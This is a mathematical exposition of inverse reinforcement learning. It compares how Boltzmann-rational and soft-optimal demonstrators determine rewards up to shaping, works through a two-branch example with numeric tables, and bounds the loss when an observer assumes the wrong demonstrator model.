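The second row is the true reward. The demonstrator behaves identically under all five rewards, but for quite different reasons. Under the true reward, it slightly prefers "left" because L is the better place. In the third row, R is the better place, and the demonstrator goes left because the move itself has a reward of 0.5. In the last row, every reward at L is negative and every reward at R is positive, but the reward for "left" is 5.2 higher than for "right", which slightly more than offsets the disadvantage of being at L.

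The fourth row shows how outside knowledge can select one reward. Suppose the observer happens to know the reward of one action in each state, and call that action a₀. Rearranging the formula gives

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − A*(s,a₀) + γE[V(s')],

where the average is over next states after a₀. Everything on the right is known except V, and the equation has one solution because γ < 1. The fourth row is what an observer would infer after assuming that "right", y at L and y at R all pay nothing. The assumption is false for both y actions, but the behaviour fits it perfectly, so the data can't reveal the mistake.

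An observer can also check whether two rewards are compatible with the same policy without computing either policy. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), a reward F can be added to any other reward without changing the ordering of policies exactly when, under F alone, all the actions available in each reachable state have the same optimal Q-value. The same test works here, with F as the difference between the two rewards. Subtracting the first row of the table from the second leaves 0 for "left", 0.2 for "right", 2 for both actions at L and 1.6 for both actions at R. If these were the rewards, "left" would be worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and "right" would be worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1. The actions tie in every state, so the two rewards are compatible with the same policy. The tied values, 1, 2 and 1.6, are the differences between the two sets of optimal values.

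### The zero-value reward

In the first row, V = 0 everywhere and the reward is the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) derives this case from potential shaping, using the potential Φ = V*, which Ng, Harada and Russell had suggested as an especially powerful choice. Shaping with this potential turns the expected reward into r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')] − V*(s), which is A*(s,a).

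We can confirm without the Bellman equation that this reward is compatible. No action has a reward above 0, so no policy can have a positive return, and always taking an action with reward 0 gives a return of exactly 0. The optimal value is therefore 0 in every state, and the Q-value of an action is its immediate reward.

That argument doesn't use P or γ, so the observer can calculate this one compatible reward from the policy and β alone. The reward gives the same policy under any discount and any transition probabilities. It also makes planning unnecessary. An agent that considers only the next reward, receives A* as that reward and chooses by a softmax with the same β would behave exactly like the far-sighted demonstrator with the true reward, so the observer can't tell them apart by watching them in this environment.

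The zero-value reward also shows why every policy that gives all actions positive probability has at least one compatible reward. It can conveniently represent the whole set of compatible rewards, because two rewards are compatible with the same policy exactly when they have the same A*.

Skalse and Abate use a close relative of the optimal advantage as one way to standardise rewards before comparing them. They fix one policy π for all rewards and replace each reward with its expected value plus γE[V^π(s')] − V^π(s), where V^π is the value of following π. This gives the advantage relative to π, and they call the operation Value-Adjusted Levelling. Their framework requires standardising to be linear, so that adding two rewards and then standardising gives the same result as standardising and then adding. Value-Adjusted Levelling is linear because V^π is linear in the reward. The optimal advantage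 is not, because V* contains a maximum. Reversing the signs of all the rewards in the example changes the optimal advantages at R from 0 and −3 to −3 and 0, whereas a linear operation would give 0 and 3.

### How much the policy determines

The two-branch example has six expected rewards, one for each pair of a non-terminal state and an action. The policy fixes three combinations of them:

- r(L,x) − r(L,y) = 0
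- r(R,x) − r(R,y) = 3
- r(Start,left) − r(Start,right) + 0.5 [r(L,x) − r(R,x)] = 0.2

The other three dimensions are the free values of V at Start, L and R. In general, a problem with n non-terminal states and k actions in each has nk expected rewards. The policy has n(k − 1) independent probabilities and fixes that many combinations of these rewards, which leaves n dimensions free. The share of the reward that the observer learns therefore grows with the number of actions, from half with two actions to 90% with ten.

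The compatible expected rewards form a flat three-dimensional surface inside a six-dimensional space, even though the maximum in the Bellman equation makes the policy depend non-linearly on the reward. A different demonstrator policy would change A* but not the term V(s) − γE[V(s')]. The surfaces for different policies are therefore parallel, and shaping a reward keeps it on the same surface.

This is specific to demonstrators whose mistakes reveal how much they lose. Skalse and colleagues also consider a perfectly optimal demonstrator that takes every optimal action with positive probability. In the example, its policy would still reveal the tie at L, but otherwise only that x is better than y at R and that "left" is better than "right". The second and third equations would therefore become inequalities, leaving five dimensions free instead of three. The permitted changes to the reward would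 also depend on the starting reward. For example, lowering the reward for y at R by 100 leaves the optimal policy unchanged here, but would change it if y were the better action. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the permitted changes are the same for every starting reward.

An unknown β, which leaves the scale of A* open, frees one more dimension unless the policy is uniform in every state.

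Many more dimensions are free when the reward depends on the next state. The example has five states including the terminal ones, so R(s,a,s') has 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 entries for transitions out of non-terminal states. Only the average reward of each of the six state-action pairs matters, which leaves 24 dimensions free. Of these, 23 are the rewards of transitions that never happen, and the last comes from changing the two payoffs of x at L while keeping their average fixed. Shaping adds 3 more, for a total of 27, and the policy fixes the remaining 3.

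Skalse and Abate count the degrees of freedom in the general case for problems without special terminal states, and show that the two kinds of freedom overlap only at the zero change. A redistribution leaves every value unchanged, while shaping lowers the value of s by Φ(s), so a change that is both must have Φ = 0. Exactly one Φ and one D therefore take any compatible reward to any other.

Rewards that depend only on state and action leave no room for redistribution, but all n dimensions of V stay free, whether or not the environment is deterministic. According to Skalse and colleagues, this restriction also limits shaping in most environments, because γΦ(s') − Φ(s) usually depends on the next state. That is right about shaping alone, but it understates the remaining ambiguity, because we can average the shaping term over next states. Suppose "left" led to L or R with equal probability.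 Shaping with Φ(L) = 1 would then add 0.5 to the reward for "left" on arrival at L and nothing on arrival at R. Replacing both additions with their average, 0.25, makes the reward a function of state and action again and leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged.

There may be no reward that depends only on the state and fits the behaviour. At R, both actions lead to T1, so a state-only reward would make them equally good, but the demonstrator prefers x by a factor of about 20.

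### The two published proofs

Skalse and colleagues prove the theorem using fixed policies. They first show that the Q-function of any policy π determines the expected reward and vice versa. For this they use the Bellman equation for π, which averages over the next action where the optimality equation takes a maximum. Uniqueness enters their argument at this step. Their Lemma C.1 then takes two rewards with the same advantages relative to π. Shaping the first with the difference between the two value functions gives it the Q-function of the second, so the shaped reward and the second reward differ only by a redistribution.

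Lemma C.2 connects this to behaviour through the earlier formula that recovers the advantages of a known base policy π₀ from softmax probabilities. Theorem C.3 then takes π₀ to be an optimal policy. Two rewards that give the same behaviour have the same most probable actions, so the same base policy is optimal under both, as Lemma C.1 requires.

This route is longer but proves more, since it covers demonstrators that evaluate their actions under some other known policy. The observer does have to know which policy that is. If an observer wrongly assumes that the demonstrator in the example values each action as if it would choose at random afterwards, the inferred advantages are 0.1 and −0.1 at Start, 0 and 0 at L, and 1.5 and −1.5 at R. Under the mistaken model, these numbers are a compatible reward. But a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with that reward would assign values of 1.5 to R and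 0 to L, and would go left with probability 0.366 instead of 0.550.

The 2024 proof of Theorem 45 in Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gets from behaviour to advantages without a base policy. It uses max A* = 0 to show that the policy and the optimal advantages determine each other. For the step from advantages to rewards, it cites Lemma 112, whose proof says only that it is analogous to Lemma 111, the corresponding result for a fixed policy. The analogy is easy to fill in by replacing the average of the Q-values under π with their maximum, which makes the potential the difference between the two optimal values.

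Lemma 111 itself contains a misprint in the shaping step. The lemma sets Φ = V₁ − V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the values of π under the two rewards, and needs a third reward R₃ that differs from R₂ by shaping and has the same Q-function as R₁. The printed definition adds γΦ(s) − Φ(s') to R₂. The correct one is

R₃(s,a,s') = R₂(s,a,s') + Φ(s) − γΦ(s').

This raises every Q-value in state s by Φ(s), as required. The printed version attaches the discount to the wrong state.

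In the example, the difference changes the demonstrator's policy. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the zero-value reward, so that Φ is 1 at Start, 2 at L and 1.6 at R. The correct formula turns R₂ back into the true expected rewards. The printed formula gives −1.5 for "left", −1.3 for "right", 1 for both actions at L, and 0.8 and −2.2 at R. Under these rewards, "right" is better than "left" by 0.1, and the demonstrator goes left with probability 0.475. Moving the discount to Φ(s') corrects the formula, and the lemma and the theorem then hold as stated.

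### States the demonstrator never reaches

So far the observer has known the policy in every non-terminal state. An observer who only sees trajectories learns nothing about unreachable states, which are those that no path of possible transitions connects to an initial state. In Theorem 3.4, Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator determine the reward up to shaping, redistribution and arbitrary changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions.

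The demonstrator eventually visits every reachable state, so the observer can estimate the policy in each one by counting how often each action is taken. The estimate becomes exact in the limit of unlimited data. Any state reachable from a reachable state is itself reachable. The reachable states therefore form a self-contained decision problem, and the theorem applies to it unchanged. Rewards in unreachable states can't affect any value inside this smaller problem, so the observer can set them to anything.

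If every episode begins at Start, all the states in the two-branch example are reachable, so the only unreachable transitions are the impossible ones, which redistribution already covers. If every episode begins at L instead, the observer sees the demonstrator choose x and y equally often and learns only that r(L,x) = r(L,y). Five of the six dimensions of the expected rewards are then free instead of three, because the two rewards at Start, the two at R and the shared reward at L can take any values. If every episode begins at R, the observer learns only that r(R,x) is 3 more than r(R,y).

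A perfectly optimal demonstrator leaves a different kind of gap, because it can avoid states that it could reach. It always goes left from Start, so the observer never sees what it would do at R. The rewards at R can still take any values, but if they are large, the reward for "right" must be low enough that the demonstrator still prefers left. For example, if the reward for x at R were 100 and the rewards for "left" and at L had their true values, the reward for "right" would have to be below −49. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes right 45% of the time, so an observer soon has direct evidence about its choices at R.

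## How the proof for soft-optimal demonstrators differs

Most earlier work on which rewards fit a noisy demonstrator concerns the soft-optimal model. Economists had proved its central result by 2002, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gave a short proof for Markov decision processes. Skalse and Abate note that identifiability studies before their own line of work covered optimal and soft-optimal policies but not Boltzmann-rational ones. For both noisy demonstrators, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor-state redistribution. The proofs differ mainly in how the observer finds the additive constant that the softmax removes from each state's Q-values.

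### The soft Bellman equation and its inversion

A soft-optimal demonstrator maximises the expected discounted sum of its rewards plus a bonus of (1/β)H(π(·|s)) at every step. H is the entropy, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is 0 when the choice is certain and log k when the agent picks uniformly among k actions. The soft Q-function satisfies

Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V_soft(s')],  where V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(βQ_soft(s,b)).

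The log-sum-exp appears because it is the most an agent can get from a single choice with an entropy bonus. For any list of action values q and any choice probabilities p,

Σ_a p_a q_a + (1/β)H(p) = LSE(q) − (1/β)KL(p ‖ softmax(βq)),

where LSE is the log-sum-exp and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best choice is therefore the softmax, and its value is the log-sum-exp.

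The denominator of the softmax is exp(βV_soft(s)), so the policy is π(a|s) = exp(β[Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s)]). Taking logarithms and substituting the Bellman equation for Q_soft gives the inversion:

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V_soft(s) − γE[V_soft(s')].

Cao and colleagues prove that, for any policy that gives every action positive probability and any function V of states, exactly one expected reward makes the policy soft-optimal with V_soft = V.

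Terminal states need more care than in the hard-maximum case. A state that loops forever with zero reward has an optimal value of zero, but a soft-optimal agent that kept choosing among |A| actions there would collect bonuses totaling log|A| / (β(1 − γ)), or 1.386 in the two-branch example. The example excludes these bonuses, so V_soft is zero at T1 and T2. Including them wouldn't change any probability in the example, because every episode lasts two steps, but it would give an agent that could finish early a reason to do so. The inversion works under either convention, as long as the observer sets V in terminal states to the value that convention gives.

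### The example under both models

The rewards, γ = 0.5 and β = 1 are the same as before. The episode ends after the action at L or R, so there are no later bonuses and the action values there are the same under both models. The models differ in the state values used to compute the action values at Start. The soft value at L is 2 + log 2 ≈ 2.693 instead of 2, and at R it is 1.6 + log(1 + e^−3) ≈ 1.649 instead of 1.6.

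| State | Action | Q* | Q_soft | Boltzmann-rational probability | Soft-optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | 1 | 1.347 | 0.550 | 0.628 |
| Start | right | 0.8 | 0.824 | 0.450 | 0.372 |
| L | x | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L | y | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| R | x | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| R | y | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The soft-optimal agent goes left more often because L offers two equally good actions, so it can choose between them at random without loss and receive the full bonus of 0.693. At R, the second action is so bad that having it available adds only 0.049. After discounting, this difference raises the advantage of "left" over "right" from 0.2 to 0.522.

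The inversion recovers the true rewards if the observer uses the true soft values, which are 1.812 at Start, 2.693 at L and 1.649 at R. For "left", log π is −0.466, so the recovered reward is −0.466 + 1.812 − 0.5 × 2.693, which is zero up to rounding. For y at R, log π is −3.049, so the recovered reward is −3.049 + 1.649 = −1.4.

### The two proofs side by side

| Step | Boltzmann-rational | Soft-optimal |
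|---|---|---|
| Value used in the recursion | V* = max of Q* over actions | V_soft = log-sum-exp of Q_soft |
| Logarithm of the policy | (1/β) log π = Q* − L, where L is the log-sum-exp of Q* | (1/β) log π = Q_soft − V_soft |
| Finding the constant | L − V* = −(1/β) × the largest log π in the state | Nothing to find |
| Action value minus state value | A* = (1/β)(log π − the largest log π) | (1/β) log π |
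| Compatible rewards | A* + V(s) − γE[V(s')] | (1/β) log π + V(s) − γE[V(s')] |
| Why V is then the state value | The largest A* is 0 | The probabilities sum to 1 |
| Reward with V = 0 | A* | (1/β) log π |

In the soft case, the constant that normalises the probabilities is also the value the agent plans with. In the hard case the two differ, so the observer has to use the most probable action as a reference before comparing the others with V*.

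Suppose a state has three actions, β = 1, and the observer knows only that the first has probability 0.3. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the value of this action is 1.204 below the value of the state. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, the action's advantage also depends on the probabilities of the other two actions. It is −0.154 if they each have probability 0.35, but −0.693 if their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. If each estimated log-probability is wrong by at most δ, the error is at most δ/β for (1/β) log π and 2δ/β for A*, because A* is computed from the difference between two log-probabilities.

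The log-sum-exp L(s) is at least the maximum and exceeds it by at most log|A|/β, because the sum of the exponentials is at least its largest term and at most |A| times that term. The gap reaches this upper limit only when all the actions tie. For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the example, the gap is 0.598 at Start, 0.693 at L and 0.049 at R, and the upper limit is log 2 ≈ 0.693. As β grows, the gap shrinks to zero and the two models converge.

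This limit compares the two constants for a single list of action values. The difference between V_soft and V* can be larger, because the soft value also includes later bonuses. At Start the difference is 0.812. In general it lies between 0 and log|A| / (β(1 − γ)), since the bonus at each step is between 0 and log|A|/β.

When V = 0, the soft representative is the log-policy. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, call this a "pseudo-reward" and verify it in one line. The log-sum-exp of the log-probabilities is log 1 = 0 in every state, so future value is always zero. Like A*, the log-policy can be calculated without knowing P or γ. The two representatives for a given policy differ by a function of the state that is generally not a shaping term, so an observer can't use one in place of the other.

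### The step that both proofs share

If every action value in a state rises by c, the state's value also rises by c, whether it is their maximum or their log-sum-exp. For the log-sum-exp, the increase multiplies the sum by exp(βc), which adds c after taking the logarithm and dividing by β. This shift property is enough to show that rewards with the same policy differ by shaping.

Let M be any rule with the shift property that turns the action values in a state into a value for the state. Suppose that two rewards r₁ and r₂ have Q-functions that satisfy

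Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + γE[M(Q_i(s',·))],  for i = 1, 2.

If they give the same softmax policy, the lemma about the softmax implies that Q₁(s,a) = Q₂(s,a) + B(s) for some function B of states. Rearranging the recursion and substituting gives

r₁(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) − γE[M(Q₁(s',·))]
= Q₂(s,a) + B(s) − γE[M(Q₂(s',·)) + B(s')]
= r₂(s,a) + B(s) − γE[B(s')].

So r₁ − r₂ = B(s) − γE[B(s')], which is the expected effect of shaping with the potential Φ = −B. As in the hard-maximum proof, B is zero at terminal states, and any remaining difference between the full rewards R₁ and R₂ is a redistribution.

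Skalse and colleagues use this argument for the soft-optimal policy, but they use a longer one that goes through a base policy for the Boltzmann-rational policy. The shorter argument works for both. B(s) absorbs the hidden constant, so the argument doesn't require finding it. The observer needs the constant only to construct a compatible reward from the policy.

The proof depends on the shift property. If a planner treated every value above 10 as 10, shaping that raised one state's value from 9 to 12 would add only 1 to the value the planner passes back, so its earlier choices could change.

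### Where uniqueness is needed

As in the hard-maximum proof, the argument above doesn't require the recursion to have a unique solution, but the converse does. If r₁ − r₂ = B(s) − γE[B(s')], the same algebra shows that Q₂ + B solves the recursion for r₁, and uniqueness then guarantees that Q₂ + B is the Q-function the demonstrator uses. Skalse and colleagues use uniqueness at the same step when they prove that shaping lowers the soft Q-function by Φ(s).

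For γ < 1, uniqueness holds for any M that has the shift property and never falls when an action value rises. Together, these properties ensure that M changes by at most d when each action value changes by at most d, so the earlier argument for the maximum applies unchanged. The shift property alone isn't enough. An agent that plans around its own future noise uses an average that has the shift property but can fall when a bad action's value rises, and its recursion can have several solutions.

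Cao and colleagues prove uniqueness in another way. Choose V, build the reward from the inversion formula, and let V_soft be any solution of the soft recursion for that reward. With g = β(V_soft − V), the recursion reduces to

exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')]).

In the state where g is largest, the right-hand side is at most exp(γ max g), so max g ≤ γ max g and g can't be positive anywhere. The same reasoning in the state where g is smallest shows that g can't be negative. So g = 0 and V_soft = V.

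The two models also differ when this argument is extended to γ = 1. Suppose the agent can reach a terminal state from every other state. The largest g can then equal the average on the right only if every possible next state also has the largest g. The policy gives every action positive probability, so repeating this step eventually reaches a terminal state, where g = 0. The largest g is therefore 0, and the soft inversion still works without discounting.

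The hard inversion can fail there, as it did in the "stay" and "quit" example. Suppose a soft-optimal demonstrator quits with probability 0.269, as the Boltzmann-rational one did. With V = 5, the formula gives rewards of −0.313 for "stay" and 3.687 for "quit", and a soft-optimal agent with these rewards still quits with probability 0.269. In the hard case the reward for "stay" was zero, so the agent could put off quitting without losing any reward. Here it is the logarithm of a probability below 1, which is negative, so each delay lowers the agent's total reward.

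### The same result in economics

Rust's dynamic discrete choice model is the economics counterpart of the soft-optimal model. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two produce the same Q-function and policy. The proof uses the fact that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is also Gumbel, centred on the log-sum-exp of their centres. The equivalence requires the hidden components of the decision maker's preferences to have a mean of zero and a scale that matches the weight of the entropy bonus.

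For Rust's decision maker, the extra 0.693 at L is the value of being able to take whichever action it happens to prefer. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator gives this option no value when it plans.

Kang traces the steps of the inversion to two earlier results. In 1993, Hotz and Miller showed that choice probabilities determine the differences between action values. In 2002, Magnac and Thesmar proved that any two rewards with the same choice probabilities differ by a potential. They also proved that the reward is unique if the observer knows the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine. Given the anchor's reward, V solves the same equation as in the hard case, with (1/β) log π in place of A*.

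Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the observer assumes "right", y at L and y at R all have zero reward. For the soft-optimal policy, V is then 2.512 at Start, 0.693 at L and 3.049 at R. The inferred rewards are 1.7 for "left", 3 for x at R and 0 for everything else, the same as for the Boltzmann-rational policy, where V was 1.7, 0 and 3. The two demonstrators behave differently, but each observer uses the right model for its own demonstrator. Both observers therefore find the same set of compatible rewards, which contains all rewards equal to the true reward plus a shaping term, and the zero-reward assumption selects the same member of that set.

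### Recent versions of the soft inversion

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 restate the soft inversion for other settings. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) let the reward change over a fixed number of time steps. The free function V then has a separate value for each state at each step and must be zero at the end. If the reward can change at every step, the ambiguity grows with the length of the problem. They write the inversion as a system of linear equations and look for the compatible reward that changes least often. The equations would also be linear for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, with A* in place of the log-policy.

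*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for any function V with a finite mean square under the expert's state distribution, then uses least squares to choose one reward from the set. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identifiability result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, where the log of a probability density replaces the log of a probability. Their β is the weight of the entropy bonus, so it corresponds to 1/β here.

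In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) apply the inversion to language-model agents. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, so the soft inversion uses the logarithm of π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s). An agent may favour an action because it leads to higher reward or because the reference policy already favoured it, and its choices alone reveal only the combined effect.

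They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on simulated web tasks with six different sets of prompts, tools and control logic. The tasks were small enough to solve exactly, which let them compare the trained model's log-probabilities with the soft-optimal ones. To remove the hidden constant, they subtracted the average over actions in each state. Training reduced the mean squared error by 69% to 90%. This brought the policies most of the way to the soft-optimal form, so even an agent trained on this objective fits the model only approximately.

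### One objective or many separate choices

The soft-optimal policy maximises a single objective over the whole trajectory. The Boltzmann-rational policy maximises a separate objective in each state s, Σ_a π(a|s)Q*(s,a) + (1/β)H(π(·|s)). Q* includes no entropy bonuses for later choices, so the agent values randomness in its current choice but ignores it when planning ahead. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) makes the same distinction between maximising entropy only at the current step and planning to reach states where entropy will be high.

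In the example, the expected reward plus bonuses from Start is 1.812 for the soft-optimal agent and 1.800 for the Boltzmann-rational agent. The loss of 0.013 is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies at Start, the only state where they differ. Mu and colleagues use the general form of this identity, which adds up the divergences along the agent's own path and discounts later ones. Excluding the bonuses, the soft-optimal agent also collects slightly more reward, 0.899 against 0.878. Its preference for L happens to protect it from the damaging mistake at R, which the Boltzmann-rational agent doesn't anticipate.

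The single objective also helps with the inverse problem. Each policy's total is linear in the reward, so the best achievable total, which is the maximum over policies, is convex in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this to fit a reward by minimising the gap between the best achievable total and the demonstrator's own. When the class of rewards is convex, every local minimum of this problem is a global one. With unlimited data, the method selects the same reward as maximum likelihood. A Boltzmann-rational policy doesn't maximise this total for its own reward, so minimising the same gap would generally not recover that reward.

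### Kinks where actions tie

The maximum has a kink wherever two actions tie, as x and y do at L. If the reward for x at L rises slightly, V*(L) rises by the same amount, but if it falls slightly, V*(L) stays at 2 because y still gives a reward of 2. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's probability of going left at Start therefore changes at a rate of 0.124 per unit of reward when the reward for x rises and 0 when it falls. For the soft-optimal demonstrator, the rate is 0.058 in both directions, because the derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to an action's value is the probability of that action.

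A method that fits rewards by following a gradient must handle these kinks. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) shows that Q* varies at a bounded rate with the reward's parameters and is therefore differentiable almost everywhere. Where it isn't, the method uses a subdifferential, a generalised slope that still exists at a kink. Exact ties between actions are rare for arbitrary rewards but not in practice, since a search that starts from zero reward begins with every action tied in every state. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) avoids the problem by replacing the maximum with smooth approximations.

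The kink also affects the inversion from policy to reward. The log-policy varies smoothly with the probabilities, and van der Laan and colleagues rely on this to derive confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward. A* contains a maximum over log-probabilities, which has a kink where actions tie for the largest. At L, both true advantages are zero, but an observer who sees 100 choices will usually see one action more often and estimate a negative advantage for the other. Averaged over many such samples, the estimated advantage of each action is about −0.08. The average error in the estimated log-probability is only about −0.005, and it shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of visits, while the average error in A* shrinks only as 1/√n.

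## Reading behaviour under the wrong one of the two models

An observer who has only a table of action probabilities must decide which kind of demonstrator produced it. Under both models, the policy determines the reward up to the same set of transformations. But for most policies, these transformations don't turn a reward compatible with the policy under one model into one compatible under the other. The rewards inferred under the two models can even have different optimal actions.

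### The gap between the two readings

With V = 0, the hard-maximum reading of an observed policy π gives the reward A* and the soft reading gives (1/β) log π. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

D(s) = −(1/β) max_b log π(b|s),

which is the same for every action in the state. This is the familiar gap between the log-sum-exp of the demonstrator's action values and the largest of them, so it lies between 0 and log|A|/β. In the two-branch example it is 0.598 at Start, 0.693 at L and 0.049 at R.

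A soft-optimal agent would lose exactly D(s) if it were left with only the best action in s. Pitis calls the entropy bonus an "option premium", meaning the value of choosing an action instead of having it imposed. In these terms, the two Bellman equations differ only in whether the agent values its own ability to choose. Pitis measures the premium relative to the agent's average action value, which makes it 0.191 at R. D is smaller because it is measured relative to the best action's value. An observer who applies the soft formula to Boltzmann-rational behaviour wrongly assumes that the demonstrator values being able to choose.

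The two sets of compatible rewards are parallel surfaces, so they either coincide or have no reward in common. They coincide only if some function Φ, zero at terminal states, satisfies

Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')|s,a] = D(s) for every state s and every action a.

In other words, all policies must be equally good for an agent that receives reward D(s) on every visit to s. This happens if actions never influence the next state. It also happens if there are no terminal states and the most probable action has the same probability in every state, in which case Φ = D/(1 − γ).

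The example fails the condition at Start. Both actions at L end the episode, so Φ(L) must be 0.693, and Φ(R) must likewise be 0.049. Then "left" requires Φ(Start) = 0.598 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.945, while "right" requires Φ(Start) = 0.598 + 0.5 × 0.049 = 0.622. These values differ, so no reward is compatible with this policy under both models.

### Boltzmann-rational behaviour read with the soft formula

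Suppose the observer applies the soft formula to the example's Boltzmann-rational policy, then looks for the best policy under the inferred reward with a hard maximum and no entropy bonus. The soft representative gives −0.598 for "left", −0.798 for "right", −0.693 for both actions at L, and −0.049 for x at R.

| Reward used for planning | Value of L | Value of R | Value of "left" | Value of "right" |
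|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard-maximum reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Soft reading | −0.693 | −0.049 | −0.945 | −0.822 |

The hard-maximum reading recovers the true gap of 0.2 in favour of "left". The soft reading makes "right" better by 0.122, so an agent that optimises the reward inferred this way goes the wrong way.

The mistake comes from the two equally good actions at L. A soft-optimal agent would get a bonus of 0.693 at L for choosing between them, so the soft observer expects a stronger preference for "left" than 55 to 45 and infers a lower reward somewhere on that branch. If the observer already knew the true rewards at L and R, the soft formula would imply that the reward for moving to L is 0.322 lower than the reward for moving to R, when both are actually zero.

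The error doesn't show in behaviour as long as the observer plans with the same soft rule and the same inverse temperature β, because this reproduces the demonstrator's policy. It appears when the observer plans with a higher β than the demonstrator's. In the example, a soft planner using the inferred reward starts to prefer "right" once its β exceeds about 2.8.

### Soft-optimal behaviour read with the hard maximum

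The opposite mistake can arise if the payoffs at R change from 1.6 and −1.4 to 2.2 and −0.8 and everything else stays the same. "Right" is then the optimal choice at Start, with a value of 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 against 1.0 for "left".

A soft-optimal demonstrator still goes left with probability 0.555. Its soft value is 2.693 at L and 2.249 at R, so its soft Q-values at Start are 1.347 for "left" and 1.124 for "right". An observer who mistakes it for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator assigns an advantage of 0 to "left" and −0.222 to "right". Optimising these advantages as a reward means always going left, which loses 0.1.

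The hard-maximum reading always makes the most probable action the best one, so an agent that optimises the recovered reward does whatever the demonstrator did most often. A soft-optimal demonstrator may favour a worse action because it leads to more options, so copying its most frequent action is a poor rule.

Both mistakes occur because the two readings disagree when the probability of "left" at Start is between 0.5 and 0.580, with the probabilities at L and R held fixed. Under the hard-maximum reading, "left" is the better action when its probability is above 0.5. Under the soft reading, "left" is better only when its log-odds exceed 0.5 × (0.693 − 0.049) = 0.322, which means a probability above 0.580. Both of the policies above fall between these thresholds, at 0.550 and 0.555.

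The range narrows as the demonstrator becomes less noisy. With the original rewards, the gap at Start is 0.2 for any β, but D shrinks as β grows, so the soft reading of Boltzmann-rational behaviour gives the correct answer, "left", once β exceeds about 1.7.

A single argument can also mix the two models. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) describes an algorithm for learning rewards from recorded data that uses the log-sum-exp backup and assumes that the expert follows a softmax policy. The paper then states in a lemma that the expert's action in each state has the largest optimal Q-value, and infers in a theorem that the expert earns the highest expected return of any policy. This can't hold for a softmax expert unless its actions all tie, because such an expert takes every action some of the time. The soft-optimal demonstrator with the modified payoffs, for example, takes the inferior action more than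 half the time. The abstract makes a weaker claim, that the expert is soft-optimal under the learned reward, which doesn't have this problem.

### How much a wrong reading can cost

Let r be the true reward of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Up to shaping, which doesn't affect how policies compare, the soft reading is r − D, the true reward minus a penalty of D(s) for every visit to a non-terminal state. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under r, and C(π) for the expected discounted sum of its penalties.

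Let π* be optimal for r and let π̂ be optimal for the soft reading. Then J(π̂) − C(π̂) ≥ J(π*) − C(π*), and rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C(π*) − C(π̂) ≤ C(π*) ≤ log|A| / (β(1 − γ)).

The second inequality holds because charges are never negative. The last holds because each charge is at most log|A|/β and the discounts sum to at most 1/(1 − γ).

We can lower the limit slightly, to γ log|A|/(β(1 − γ)), because both policies start in the same state and have the same charge there, so their charges can differ only from the second step onwards. In the example, this limit is 0.693 and the actual loss is 0.2. We can modify the example to bring the loss as close to the limit as we like. If L and R return to themselves forever, with two equally good actions at L and one overwhelmingly better action at R, the charges at L add up to 0.693 after discounting to Start, while those at R are almost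 zero. "Left" could then be better by nearly 0.693, and "right" would still be the choice under the soft reading.

For a soft-optimal demonstrator and a hard-maximum observer, D becomes a bonus instead of a charge, and the same steps give the same limit.

The guarantee is useful when β is large and the future is heavily discounted, but otherwise it is too loose to be of much use. With ten actions, β = 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, the bound is about 228 units of reward.

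### Which demonstrators each model tolerates

So far, the observer has assumed one of the two models while the demonstrator followed the other. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked more generally when an observer can assume the wrong model and still infer an adequate reward. In their set-up, the observer assumes one rule for turning rewards into policies, the demonstrator follows another, and the observer infers a reward that produces the observed policy under the assumed rule. The observer's model is robust to the demonstrator's if every reward inferred this way is equivalent to the true one. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and their stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

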